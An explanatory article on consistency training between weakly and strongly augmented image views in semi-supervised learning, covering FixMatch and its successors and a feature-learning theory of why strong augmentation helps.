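# Consistency between weakly and strongly augmented views in semi-supervised learning, and how strong augmentation makes networks learn new features

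## What are weak and strong views, and why make a network agree on them?

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, mostly because labelling is expensive. Images are cheap to collect, but a person, sometimes an expert, has to label them. In medical imaging, a label can mean an outline drawn pixel by pixel, which *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) still describes as slow and expensive work.

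In one family of these methods, the network classifies a lightly altered copy of an image, and training then pushes it towards the same answer on a heavily altered copy of that image. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version, *FixMatch*, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, car and boat. With 250 labelled photographs and the rest unlabelled, their network misclassified about 5% of the test images. The supervised baseline, the same network trained only on the labelled photographs, misclassified about 40%.

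That is a large gap for a method whose extra training targets all come from the network itself. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the gap arises because strong augmentation sometimes removes the part of an image the network relies on, so the network has to learn to use another part. The paper proves a version of this explanation for a small network and idealised images.

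### Labels, probabilities and loss

An image classifier computes one score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores F₁, …, Fₖ into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ) / (exp(F₁) + … + exp(Fₖ))

Suppose the classes are car, truck and cat, and a photograph gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the car a probability of 0.67, the truck 0.24 and the cat 0.09. Training compares these probabilities with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.4 if the photograph shows a car and about 2.4 if it shows a cat. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. Once the network gives a photograph's correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the steps are tiny, so that photograph has almost no further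 effect on the weights.

Supervised training doesn't work on an unlabelled photograph, because computing the loss requires a correct class. A pseudo-label, the class with the highest predicted probability, can serve as the target instead. Pseudo-labels are commonly ignored if their probability falls below a confidence threshold, which is 0.95 in most of the FixMatch experiments. But training on a pseudo-label does little good if the network sees the same image that produced it. This moves a prediction of 0.96 for "car" towards 1, and if the photograph shows a truck, the network becomes more confident in the wrong class.

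### The wheel and the headlight

A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the class. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the example of a car, which can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but a photograph of a car facing the camera may show no wheel. The explanation here needs only two of these features, the wheel and the headlight.

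Suppose that at some point in training the network's prediction depends on the wheel but not the headlight. Painting over the wheel lowers the predicted probability of "car", but painting over the headlight doesn't change it. The wheel is a learned feature and the headlight is an unlearned one. This network classifies side views correctly but fails when the car faces the camera. Using a mathematical model of such images, Allen-Zhu and Li show that ordinary training on labels tends to end in this state.

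Real networks do use separate parts of a car. Li and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that contributed most to a prediction, to a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. In different photographs, Grad-CAM highlighted a wheel, a rear-view mirror, a front light and a door. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that a class has several independent features. That slightly overstates the evidence, because a region may contribute to a prediction without being sufficient for it. The wheel-only network is also a simplification, though a useful one, since this single network uses at least four parts of a car.

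### What an alteration does to the car

Augmentation means altering a training image to make a new one, which researchers often call a view. The theory uses "multi-view" in a different sense, for images that show several features of their class. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, might show a car at a slight angle, with one wheel and one headlight clearly visible.

A horizontal flip mirrors the picture, so the headlight moves from the right to the left and nothing disappears. A small shift slides the picture by a few pixels. Sohn and colleagues allow up to 12.5% of the width and height, which is four pixels here. A headlight at the edge might drop out of the frame, but normally the car keeps all its visible parts. Flips and small shifts are weak augmentation, which leaves almost all of the content in place. In their proofs, Li and colleagues treat it as no change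 at all.

CutOut does more damage to the image. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) blank a square around a random pixel. On CIFAR-10 the square is 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image if it lies wholly inside the frame. They found that letting the square extend past the edge was critical to good performance, probably because the network then also trains on some images that remain largely visible. If a wheel is six pixels across and well away from the border, the square hides all of it for 121 of the 1,024 possible centres, or about 12%. More often the square covers part of the wheel or misses it.

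DeVries and Taylor first tried a targeted version, which masked the regions that produced the strongest activations inside the network, often heads, legs or wheels. Masking random squares worked just as well, so they kept that simpler method. This is some evidence against the idea that masking helps by hiding the most important part, although they tested it only with labelled images.

Colour distortions remove content in another way. Solarisation inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold, so a bright headlight can turn dark while a black tyre stays black. FixMatch's version of RandAugment can lower brightness to as little as 5%, which leaves the picture nearly black and both features hard to make out. RandAugment picks operations like these at random from a list that also includes rotations, shears and contrast changes. CutOut and RandAugment are both forms of strong augmentation, a heavy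 change that can remove part of an image's content. It doesn't always do so, and one operation in RandAugment's list leaves the image unchanged.

### Agreement as a training signal

Consistency regularisation is a training term that penalises a network for giving different predictions on altered copies of one input. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between two lists of class probabilities:

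‖p(first copy) − p(second copy)‖²

This expression contains no label, so it applies to unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. Using it requires assuming that the alteration does not change the class. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, count an augmentation as valid only if every altered copy has the same true label as the original. A mirrored car is still a car, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2, and Sohn and colleagues leave flips out when they train on house numbers. Whether CutOut preserves the class depends on where the square lands. A car with a hidden wheel is still a car, but a square over most of a small car leaves too little to classify. The assumption concerns only the class, so an alteration can delete a feature and still satisfy it.

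Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, were the first to propose such a penalty. They made "child" networks from one parent by adding noise, for instance by switching off randomly chosen units (dropout), and penalised disagreement between the children's outputs. When they trained with every label in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the penalty gave 1.08% error, about the same as ordinary dropout's 1.05%. Unlike dropout alone, the penalty also worked on digits without labels.

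Two years later, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, applied the idea to randomly transformed images. They passed each image through the network four or five times, with fresh randomness each time, and penalized the sum of squared differences over all pairs of predictions. They reasoned that the predictions should match because an image belongs to only one class. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the penalty cut the error from 5.44% to 0.76%. They didn't transform the digits in that experiment, so all the variation came from randomness inside the network. They also noticed that a network could make its predictions perfectly consistent but useless by outputting the same probabilities for every image. They therefore added a second penalty that pushes each prediction towards a single class,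 which reduced the error further, to 0.55%.

*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) cut the number of passes to two, in a method called the Π-model, and ran into the same problem in practice. Laine and Aila had to raise the weight of the penalty slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data, because a faster rise easily left the network stuck in a solution with no meaningful classification. They also noted that a target taken from a single pass is noisy, so their second method, temporal ensembling, uses a running average of the network's past predictions for each image. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 34.85% for the supervised baseline, 12.36% for the Π-model and 12.16% for temporal ensembling.

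In Mean Teacher, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights rather than its predictions. A second network, the teacher, supplies the targets, and after every training step its weights θ′ move a little towards the weights θ of the network in training:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

with α at 0.99 early on and 0.999 later. On house numbers with 250 labels, the supervised baseline had an error of 27.77%, the Π-model 9.69% and Mean Teacher 4.35%. Tarvainen and Valpola were frank about the danger in all such schemes. The targets may be wrong, and too much weight on them prevents the network from learning anything new, a hazard they call confirmation bias. They saw two ways to get better targets. One was to choose the teacher more carefully, which is what they did. The other was to choose the alteration more carefully.

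### Too light on both sides, or too heavy

These methods compared copies that had gone through the same kind of alteration, usually a light one. Both copies of the car therefore show the wheel, and the wheel-only network predicts "car" for both. Because the predictions are almost the same, the penalty barely changes the weights and does nothing to make the network learn the headlight. The penalty does help on images where a shift of four pixels is enough to change the prediction, and the error rates above show how much.

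Xie and colleagues also objected to simple noise because it changes an image only locally, and they expected large, varied changes to work better. Sohn and colleagues tested this in FixMatch by using weak augmentation on both copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. This result alone overstates the case against weak augmentation, because Mean Teacher, which also used it on both sides, reached about 68% with the same number of labels in Sohn and colleagues' reimplementation. The collapse was probably due in part to FixMatch turning predictions into all-or-nothing pseudo-labels.

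Heavy changes on both copies fail for a different reason. If the square covers the wheel in the copy that supplies the target, the wheel-only network has nothing to respond to, and the target may be "truck" or spread over all the classes. In *ReMixMatch*, Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tried strong augmentation in MixMatch, an earlier method that averages the predictions on two altered copies to make a target, and training did not converge. They suspected that predictions on heavily altered copies differed so much that their average meant little. When Sohn and colleagues used strong augmentation to make the target in FixMatch, training diverged early.

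Berthelot and colleagues take the target from a weakly augmented copy of an image, which they call the anchor, and train the network to reproduce it on several strongly augmented copies. Xie and colleagues had used a similar method a few months earlier, and FixMatch later adopted it. The target is as good as the network's prediction on a nearly intact image, and the strongly augmented copies are different enough that the network can learn from matching it.

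Training the network to agree on both copies works, but it is not obvious why this teaches the network anything new. The weak copy of the car shows the wheel and the headlight, and the network already classifies it correctly. The strong copy shows less of the same car, and its target is the network's own output on the weak copy, so it adds no new label or content.

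## How does FixMatch learn from an unlabelled image, step by step?

FixMatch took its uneven pair of views from two methods of 2019, neither of which adopted them to make a network learn missing features. Xie and colleagues called theirs Unsupervised Data Augmentation, or UDA. They knew that some augmentations help ordinary supervised training more than others, and they guessed that the same ones would help most on unlabelled images. Their error rates on CIFAR-10 bore this out:

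| Augmentation | All 50,000 images labelled | 4,000 labelled, the rest unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| CutOut | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |

The stronger augmentations cut the error by about one percentage point when every image had a label, and by more than six points when most images had no label.

UDA takes its target from a copy with only crops and flips. The reason was practical: labelled images get the same crops and flips during training, so the network makes its target prediction on the kind of image it has practised on. It then has to match that target on a copy altered by RandAugment. UDA skips an image if the highest predicted probability is not above 0.8. It also sharpens the target, which means dividing the scores by a temperature T below one before applying softmax:

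pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/T) / (exp(F₁/T) + … + exp(Fₖ/T))

With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, UDA's temperature of 0.4 raises the car's probability from 0.67 to 0.92. As the temperature approaches zero, the top class gets all the probability and the target becomes a pseudo-label. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, UDA reached 68.78% accuracy with a tenth of the labels, while the supervised baseline reached 58.84%, even with RandAugment applied to its labelled images.

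Berthelot and colleagues adopted the same arrangement after strongly augmenting both views had failed, and called it augmentation anchoring. Their method, ReMixMatch, trains on eight strong copies of each image. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 7.32% with one strong copy, 5.94% with eight and 5.93% with sixteen. ReMixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels (MixUp), trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and rescales predictions so that each class comes up about as often as it does among the labelled images (distribution alignment).

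RandAugment, as UDA and FixMatch use it, draws the strength of each operation at random from a fixed range. CTAugment, Berthelot and colleagues' alternative, adjusts the strength during training. It divides the range into bins and keeps testing them on labelled images. The closer the network's prediction is to the true label, the higher the bin's weight, and training uses only bins with a weight above 0.8. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, this cut-off gave an error of 6.25%. The error rose to 10.51% with a cut-off of 0.5, which allows harsher distortions, and to 18.47% with a cut-off of 0.95, which allows only distortions the network already handles well.

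### One training step

Sohn and colleagues kept the pairing of weakly and strongly augmented views and dropped most of the other components. W(u) is a weakly augmented copy of an image u, S(u) is a strongly augmented copy, and p(·) is the network's list of class probabilities. H(y, p) is the cross-entropy loss of the probabilities p for the target class y. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw B labelled images x₁, …, x_B with labels y₁, …, y_B, and μB unlabelled images u₁, …, u_μB. Sohn and colleagues used B = 64 and μ = 7, so 448 unlabelled images.
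2. Compute the ordinary supervised loss on weak copies of the labelled images: Lₛ = (1/B) Σ H(y_b, p(W(x_b))).
3. Predict class probabilities for a weak copy of each unlabelled image: q_b = p(W(u_b)).
4. Take the most probable class in q_b as the pseudo-label ŷ_b. Set m_b = 1 if its probability is at least the confidence threshold τ = 0.95, and m_b = 0 otherwise.
5. Compute the loss on strong copies of the same images: Lᵤ = (1/μB) Σ m_b · H(ŷ_b, p(S(u_b))).
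6. Change the weights by one gradient step to lower the total loss, L = Lₛ + λᵤLᵤ, with λᵤ = 1.

The labelled images also go into the unlabelled pool, without their labels. Training runs for 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, while the learning rate falls from 0.03 to about 0.006. Each step uses 448 images from this pool, so each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images appears about 9,400 times, with two new views each time. An alteration that hides a particular part of an image 1% of the time will therefore hide it more than 90 times. Sohn and colleagues test with a running average of the weights, much as Mean Teacher does, but use the current weights to produce the pseudo-labels.

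Gradient descent treats the pseudo-label as a constant. Xie and colleagues state this explicitly for UDA, where a fixed copy of the current weights produces the target. The FixMatch paper leaves it implicit, but it follows almost automatically from using hard labels. A tiny change in the weights normally changes neither the top class nor whether its probability clears the threshold, so the gradient through both is zero. A step can therefore lower Lᵤ only through the prediction on the strong view, and the loss does not reward making the weak-view prediction less confident to match it. The weak-view prediction still shifts a little because both views go through the same weights, and the updated network produces the next pseudo-label.

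### Two photographs of dogs

Suppose a batch contains just two unlabelled photographs, both of dogs. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 on the weak view of the first. This passes the threshold of 0.95, so "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. In the strong view, a CutOut square covers the dog's head and the probability of "dog" drops to 0.30. The loss for this photograph is −ln 0.30 = 1.20.

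The network gives "dog" a probability of only 0.80 on the weak view of the second photograph. This is below the threshold, so FixMatch discards the photograph for this step, even though the prediction is correct. The strong view doesn't affect that decision. The discarded photograph adds zero loss but still counts in the average, so Lᵤ = (1.20 + 0)/2 = 0.60.

The size of the gradient determines how much the first photograph changes the network. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the pseudo-label and 0 for every other class. On the strong view, the derivative for "dog" is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, so the training step raises the dog score substantially and lowers the others. Training on the weak view with the same pseudo-label would give a loss of 0.03 and a derivative of 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, which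 is about 23 times smaller than the strong view's.

This partly explains how a network can learn from its own output. The strong view covers part of the dog, so the network has to reproduce its existing answer from what is still visible, which is harder. If the first animal were really a cat, all these numbers would be the same, and the step would push the network just as hard towards the wrong class.

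### Which pseudo-labels to use

Early in training few predictions reach 0.95, so Lᵤ starts near zero and grows as the network becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues think this is why FixMatch can do without the slow increase in weight that Laine and Aila needed for the Π-model. They also trained with other thresholds on one set of 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and measured the pseudo-labels at the end of training:

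| Threshold | Unlabelled images used | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The table supports this, but the threshold seems to contribute little of FixMatch's gain here. With ten classes, a threshold of 0.25 filters out almost nothing, and using it lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. FixMatch beats the supervised baseline by more than 35 points. Replacing hard pseudo-labels with sharpened ones made no significant difference as long as a threshold was in place.

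Several later methods keep the two views and change how much each pseudo-label counts. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabelled images that the network has confidently assigned to each class, then divides each count by the largest class's count to get a ratio β. The class's threshold is 0.95 · β/(2 − β). If dogs have 3,000 confident predictions and the nine other classes have 5,000 each, β for dogs is 0.6 and their threshold falls to 0.41, so the second dog photograph now counts. Early on, when most images have no confident prediction yet, the divisor is the number of images without one, which keeps all the thresholds low.

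*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) drops the fixed threshold of 0.95. Its overall threshold is a running average of the network's highest class probability on each unlabelled image. With ten classes, this starts at 0.1 and rises as the network grows more confident. To get the threshold for a class, FreeMatch multiplies the overall threshold by the average probability the network gives that class, then divides by the highest average for any class. If the overall threshold is 0.9 and dogs average 0.08 against a maximum of 0.12, the threshold for dogs is 0.6. FreeMatch also adds a loss that encourages the network to spread its predictions over the classes. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses FreeMatch as a reference point, setting out its formulas alongside the thresholds of FixMatch and FlexMatch.

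Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, point out that a threshold is a weight that jumps from zero to one, and they replace the jump with a slope. An image counts fully if its confidence c is at or above the running mean m. Below the mean its weight is

exp(−(c − m)² / 2s²)

where s measures the spread of recent confidences. With m = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the second dog photograph gets a weight of 0.61. SoftMatch also raises the weights of classes that the network rarely predicts, but leaves their pseudo-labels unchanged.

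*Dash* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2021) instead filters images by their loss on the strong view. After ten epochs with no filter, Dash keeps an image only if this loss is below a limit. The limit starts at the average loss on the labelled images and shrinks by a factor of 1.27 every nine epochs until it reaches 0.05, when Dash switches from sharpened soft targets to hard pseudo-labels. If the limit starts at 1, it reaches 0.05 after roughly 130 of the 1,024 epochs. From then on, Dash discards the first dog photograph, which has a loss of 1.20, and keeps only strong views on which the network already gives the pseudo-label a probability of at least about 0.95. This fits poorly with any explanation in which the network learns from the strong views it finds difficult. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Xu and colleagues report an error of 4.56% for Dash and 5.07% for FixMatch. But when Wang and colleagues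 reran both methods in shared code, Dash did slightly worse, with 5.16% against 4.86%.

FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch improve on FixMatch mainly when labels are very scarce. With 40 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 7.47% for FixMatch, 4.97% for FlexMatch, 4.90% for FreeMatch and 4.91% for SoftMatch. With 250 labels, all four were between 4.8% and 5.0%. These figures come from later reruns and are not comparable with the original FixMatch results. At least the reruns by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues use the best checkpoint of each run, which lowers the reported error for every method.

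Lower thresholds can also increase error. With 40 labelled images of house numbers, FlexMatch's error was 8.19% and FixMatch's was 3.81%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the wrong pseudo-labels that FlexMatch accepts early in training. On the same data, Wang and colleagues had to keep FreeMatch's thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95, close to FixMatch's fixed threshold of 0.95.

### What happens when the views change

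Sohn and colleagues also varied the augmentation of the image that produces the pseudo-label, again with 250 CIFAR-10 labels. Training diverged early when they augmented this image strongly, and the network overfitted to its own pseudo-labels when they didn't augment it at all. So the light flips and shifts also help, since they vary the image while leaving it easy to classify.

FixMatch collapses with two weak views, but ReMixMatch still trains after the same change, so it gives a better measure of how much strong augmentation helps. Berthelot and colleagues measured an error of 12.51% for ReMixMatch without strong augmentation, compared with 5.94% for the full method with the same number of labels. Removing weak augmentation instead raised the error to 29.36%. UDA also trained stably with crops and flips alone, though with 4,000 labels. Besides its hard pseudo-labels, FixMatch's lack of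 distribution alignment may contribute to the collapse, because nothing stops bad pseudo-labels from leading to more bad ones.

Sohn and colleagues then tested the parts of the strong augmentation separately. By default, FixMatch applies CTAugment or RandAugment and then CutOut, which masks a square of the image. The error was 4.84% with CTAugment and CutOut together, and 6.15% with either one alone. These results come from a single set of labelled images, but the standard deviation across five such sets was 0.33 points, so a rise of 1.3 points is probably real. Either masking a square or applying a mixture of mostly colour and shape distortions gives most of the benefit. The CTAugment result doesn't completely rule out masking as the cause, because CTAugment's operations include a square mask.

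Sohn and colleagues also tested whether any sufficiently different view would work. Replacing the strong augmentation with blends of two images gave an error of 10.99%. Replacing it with adversarial perturbations, small changes calculated to disturb the network's prediction as much as possible, gave 32.26%. The supervised baseline had an error of about 42%, so even the adversarial version learned something from the unlabelled images. But a view that is hard for the network is evidently not enough. Adversarial perturbations leave the dog's head visible, whereas CutOut can remove it. The comparison is imperfect because the threshold was lowered to 0.5 for the adversarial version.

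FixMatch is also sensitive to its optimizer settings. Raising the momentum (the fraction of the previous step carried into the next) from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error from 4.84% to 21.97%. A weight decay (a penalty on large weights) ten times too large or too small could raise the error by ten percentage points or more. Both effects are far larger than that of removing CutOut, so comparisons between separately tuned versions of FixMatch need some caution.

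### From 250 labels to ten

In 2020 FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, compared with 93.73% for ReMixMatch, the previous best. With 40 labels, four per class, it reached 88.61%, compared with about 35% for the supervised baseline. Sohn and colleagues also used strong augmentation in their supervised baselines, so the gain came from the unlabelled images rather than from strongly augmenting the labelled ones.

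Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labelled images, changing only the random seed, and got errors from 5.46% to 13.32%. In *LayerMatch*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2024) saw accuracy swing and suddenly drop within a single run. They traced this instability to the network's final layer, which turns its internal description of an image into class scores. Accuracy improved markedly when they let pseudo-labels train every layer except that one. This suggests that pseudo-labels are more useful for learning to describe images than for separating the classes in the final layer.

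Sohn and colleagues reduced the labelled data to one image per class. They drew four random sets of ten images and trained four times on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, with a median of 64.28%. It varied much less between runs on the same set, from 61% to 67% for one set and 68% to 75% for another, so the choice of images seemed to matter more than randomness in training.

To check this, the FixMatch paper used an existing ranking of the CIFAR-10 training images from most to least typical of their class. Nobody could choose labelled images this way in practice, because making the ranking required all the labels. With the same unlabelled images each time, ten highly typical labelled images gave a median accuracy of 78%, and ten from the middle of the ranking gave 65%. With ten outliers, accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Pseudo-labels can only build on what the network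 has already learned from its labelled images, and it learned too little from the ten outliers to start improving.

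## Why does training on labels leave some features unlearned?

The wheel-only network illustrates a theorem by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a small network trained on labels stops after learning one feature per class. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks gives fewer errors than using any one of them, even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

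### Images made of patches

In this model, an image is a list of P patches, and each patch x_p is a vector of d numbers. With k classes, P is k², so an image has 10,000 patches when there are 100 classes. Each class has two features, which are unit vectors. For cars, these might be the wheel and the headlight. All features are at right angles to each other, so a filter tuned to the wheel doesn't respond to the headlight or to any feature of a cat.

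A feature v appears in a few patches of the image, where

x_p = z_p v + noise

and z_p is the feature's strength in that patch. Adding up z_p over the patches that contain a feature gives its total strength in the image, which depends on the kind of image:

| Feature | Multi-view image | Single-view image |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the image's class | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| The other feature of that class | at least 1 | about k^(−0.01) |
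| Stray features of other classes | at most 0.4 | close to 0 |

The stray features are there because real images contain them. For example, a car's headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. Every patch also contains random noise and faint traces of other features.

Most images are multi-view, and a small fraction μ are single-view. Allen-Zhu and Li introduce the model with an example in which 80% of images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Their theorem requires single-view images to be much rarer. In its main setting, a training set of any size has about k^1.2 of them, where k is the number of classes. With 100 classes, that is about 250 images, or two or three per class.

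The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" k, and its constants make little sense for ordinary datasets. With 100 classes (k = 100), k^(−0.01) is 0.95, so the supposedly missing headlight would appear at almost full strength. The proofs also allow k^(−0.2), which is still 0.40. The argument is useful for the mechanism it describes, but it can't be used to predict accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### A network that mutes weak responses

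The network has m filters for each class. A filter is a weight vector w that the network compares with every patch by taking their inner product ⟨w, x_p⟩, which is large when the patch points in the same direction as the filter. The score for class i is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ φ(⟨wᵢ,ᵣ, x_p⟩)

where the sums run over the m filters of class i and all P patches. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.

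The function φ is a smoothed ReLU. An ordinary ReLU outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The smoothed version also shrinks small positive numbers:

- φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0
- φ(z) = z^q / (q·ϱ^(q−1)) if 0 ≤ z ≤ ϱ
- φ(z) = z − (1 − 1/q)ϱ if z ≥ ϱ

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly take q = 4. If ϱ is 0.2, φ turns a response of 1 into 0.85 and a response of 0.02 into 0.000005. If the network simply summed its responses, the faint traces could outweigh a real feature. With 100 classes, each patch can hold a trace of strength 0.001, so the traces in 10,000 patches can add up to 10, while a real feature has strength 1. After φ shrinks each trace, they add up to almost nothing.

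### The gradient after one feature is enough

The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is −ln p_y. Writing out the softmax gives

L = −F_y + ln(exp(F₁) + … + exp(F_k))

The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p_y − 1, so the upward push on that score is 1 − p_y. With ten classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.1, so the push is about 0.9. The push falls to 0.5 when the probability reaches 0.5, and to 0.01 when it reaches 0.99.

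The push reaches a filter w of the correct class through the chain rule. One image changes the filter in the direction

(1 − p_y) · Σₚ φ′(⟨w, x_p⟩) x_p

The factor 1 − p_y is the same whichever feature raised the probability. Once the wheel alone has brought the probability of "car" to 0.99, the update for the headlight is also multiplied by 0.01, even if no filter has learned the headlight.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of cars. Three show only the wheel, three show only the headlight, and the other 994 show both. At the start, each photograph that shows a headlight pushes the network towards learning it with a strength of 0.9, so the average over all 1,000 is about 0.9. Once the network has learned the wheel, the 994 photographs that show both push with a strength of only 0.01. The three headlight-only photographs still push with about 0.9, but they add just 0.003 to the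 average. The average push towards the headlight is now 0.013, about a seventieth of what it was.

The slope φ′ further slows learning of the headlight. For small responses z, the slope is (z/ϱ)³, so with ϱ = 0.2, a filter whose response to the headlight is 0.02 has a slope of 0.001, compared with 1 for a filter that has learned the wheel.

### The initialisation lottery

Before training, the filters are random vectors, and by chance some point slightly towards the wheel and others slightly towards the headlight. A filter that is better aligned with a feature learns it faster, because the slope grows with the cube of the response. In simplified form, the alignment a grows at a rate proportional to a³.

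Under that equation, a small initial lead can decide which feature the network learns. If the best wheel filter starts with an alignment 10% higher than the best headlight filter, the headlight filter's alignment has only reached 2.4 times its tiny starting value by the time the wheel filter's becomes large. The predicted probability of "car" then rises, the gradient shrinks, and the headlight filter barely changes after that. With a different random seed, the headlight filter could have started ahead.

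The draw is not necessarily fair. Write a₁ and a₂ for the best starting alignments with the two features, and S₁ and S₂ for the features' strengths in the training images, measured by averaging the sum of z_p^q. Apart from a small margin to exclude near-ties, feature 1 wins if

a₁ / a₂ > (S₂ / S₁)^(1/(q−2))

With q = 4, a headlight that is 10% weaker than the wheel in every patch needs a starting alignment more than 20% better than the wheel's to be learned first. A headlight half as strong needs an alignment four times better, and with many random filters, the best starting alignments for the two features rarely differ by that much. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature always has some chance of being learned first, though the chance can be small.

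It is unclear how much of this carries over to other networks. The proofs require q to be at least 3. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive response from the start, so with it, both features in this small network would probably begin growing together. In deep networks, other mechanisms can make one feature's early lead grow, but the theorem does not cover them.

### The images left over

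After the network learns the wheel, it still misclassifies the few photographs that show only a headlight. It eventually fits them by memorising their noise instead of learning the headlight. Each image has its own random noise, and in a space with very many dimensions, one image's noise barely overlaps with another's. The weights can therefore use a particular training image's noise to produce the right label without changing the predictions on other images. Once the network has memorised these photographs, they also stop causing changes to the weights.

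Training accuracy is now 100%. The network still misclassifies a new photograph with only a headlight, because memorisation doesn't help with noise it has never seen. Half of the single-view images show the learned feature, and the network reliably classifies these correctly. It reliably misclassifies the other half, which show the unlearned feature, so its accuracy on single-view images is 50%. Since single-view images make up a fraction μ of the test set, the overall error is about μ/2, and the theorem bounds it between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.

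Li and colleagues compare this supervised result with FixMatch. They measure how well a network has learned a class's feature by adding up the positive alignments between that feature and all the class's filters. After supervised training, this sum is large for one of each class's two features and close to zero for the other. In their theorem, training for longer does not change this.

The result depends on single-view images being rare. If headlight-only photographs were common, they would keep producing a large gradient that the network could not easily eliminate by memorising them, and labels alone could teach it both features. The proposed explanation of FixMatch is that strong augmentation creates such photographs from unlabelled ones.

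### What ensembles and distillation reveal

If each network learns a random selection of features, several networks together should cover more features than one. In the theorem, an average over a modest number of networks (an ensemble) has learned both features of every class, and its error falls below 0.001μ. A single network can then learn the ensemble's features through distillation, which trains it to reproduce both the ensemble's probabilities and the labels.

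Distillation works in this model because of stray features, which are faint features of one class in images of another. For example, a photograph of a car may contain a faint trace of a cat's eye. An ensemble that has learned both the eye and ear features of cats gives "cat" a slightly higher probability for this photograph, while a network that has learned only the ears does not. To match the ensemble, the network has to learn the eye feature from a photograph it already classifies correctly.

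Allen-Zhu and Li tested these ideas on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They compared ordinary networks with linearised ones, in which the random starting weights fix the features for good and training only adjusts how much each one counts:

| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Ordinary network (ResNet-28-2) | Linearised network (ResNet-10-4) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.38% (mean of ten) | 31.90% (best of ten) |
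| Ten networks, trained separately and averaged | 81.13% | 38.32% |
| Ten networks, trained jointly as one | 73.18% | 41.47% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 79.03% | 31.38% |
| One network distilled from another single network | 78.12% | 27.64% |

In the third row, joint training uses the same ten networks and data as the ensemble, but for ordinary networks it scores nearly eight percentage points lower. This fits the vanishing gradient explanation well. As soon as one of the ten networks has learned the wheel, their shared prediction is confident and all ten stop learning. Linearised networks have no features to learn, and for them joint training scores higher than the ensemble.

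The ordinary networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, so the ensemble's gain of almost five points can't come from compensating for a few bad runs. The networks must be making different mistakes. Heatmaps for photographs of cars also showed ten ResNet-34 networks responding to different parts of the same car. Averaging ten networks distilled from the ensemble added only 1.4 points, as expected if each had learned most of the same features.

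In another experiment, new networks received only a fraction of the channels in an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet. With an eighth of the channels, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.12% to 69.21%, but the ensemble's fell only from 79.63% to 78.20%. For a network five times as wide, even the single networks lost less than two points. So the information needed to classify an image is present several times over. This is weaker than the model's assumption that each class has separate features, each sufficient on its own.

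On artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions without such redundancy, ensembles barely improved accuracy, even though accuracy varied more between single networks than it did on CIFAR. This is evidence against the common view that ensembles help simply by averaging out random variation.

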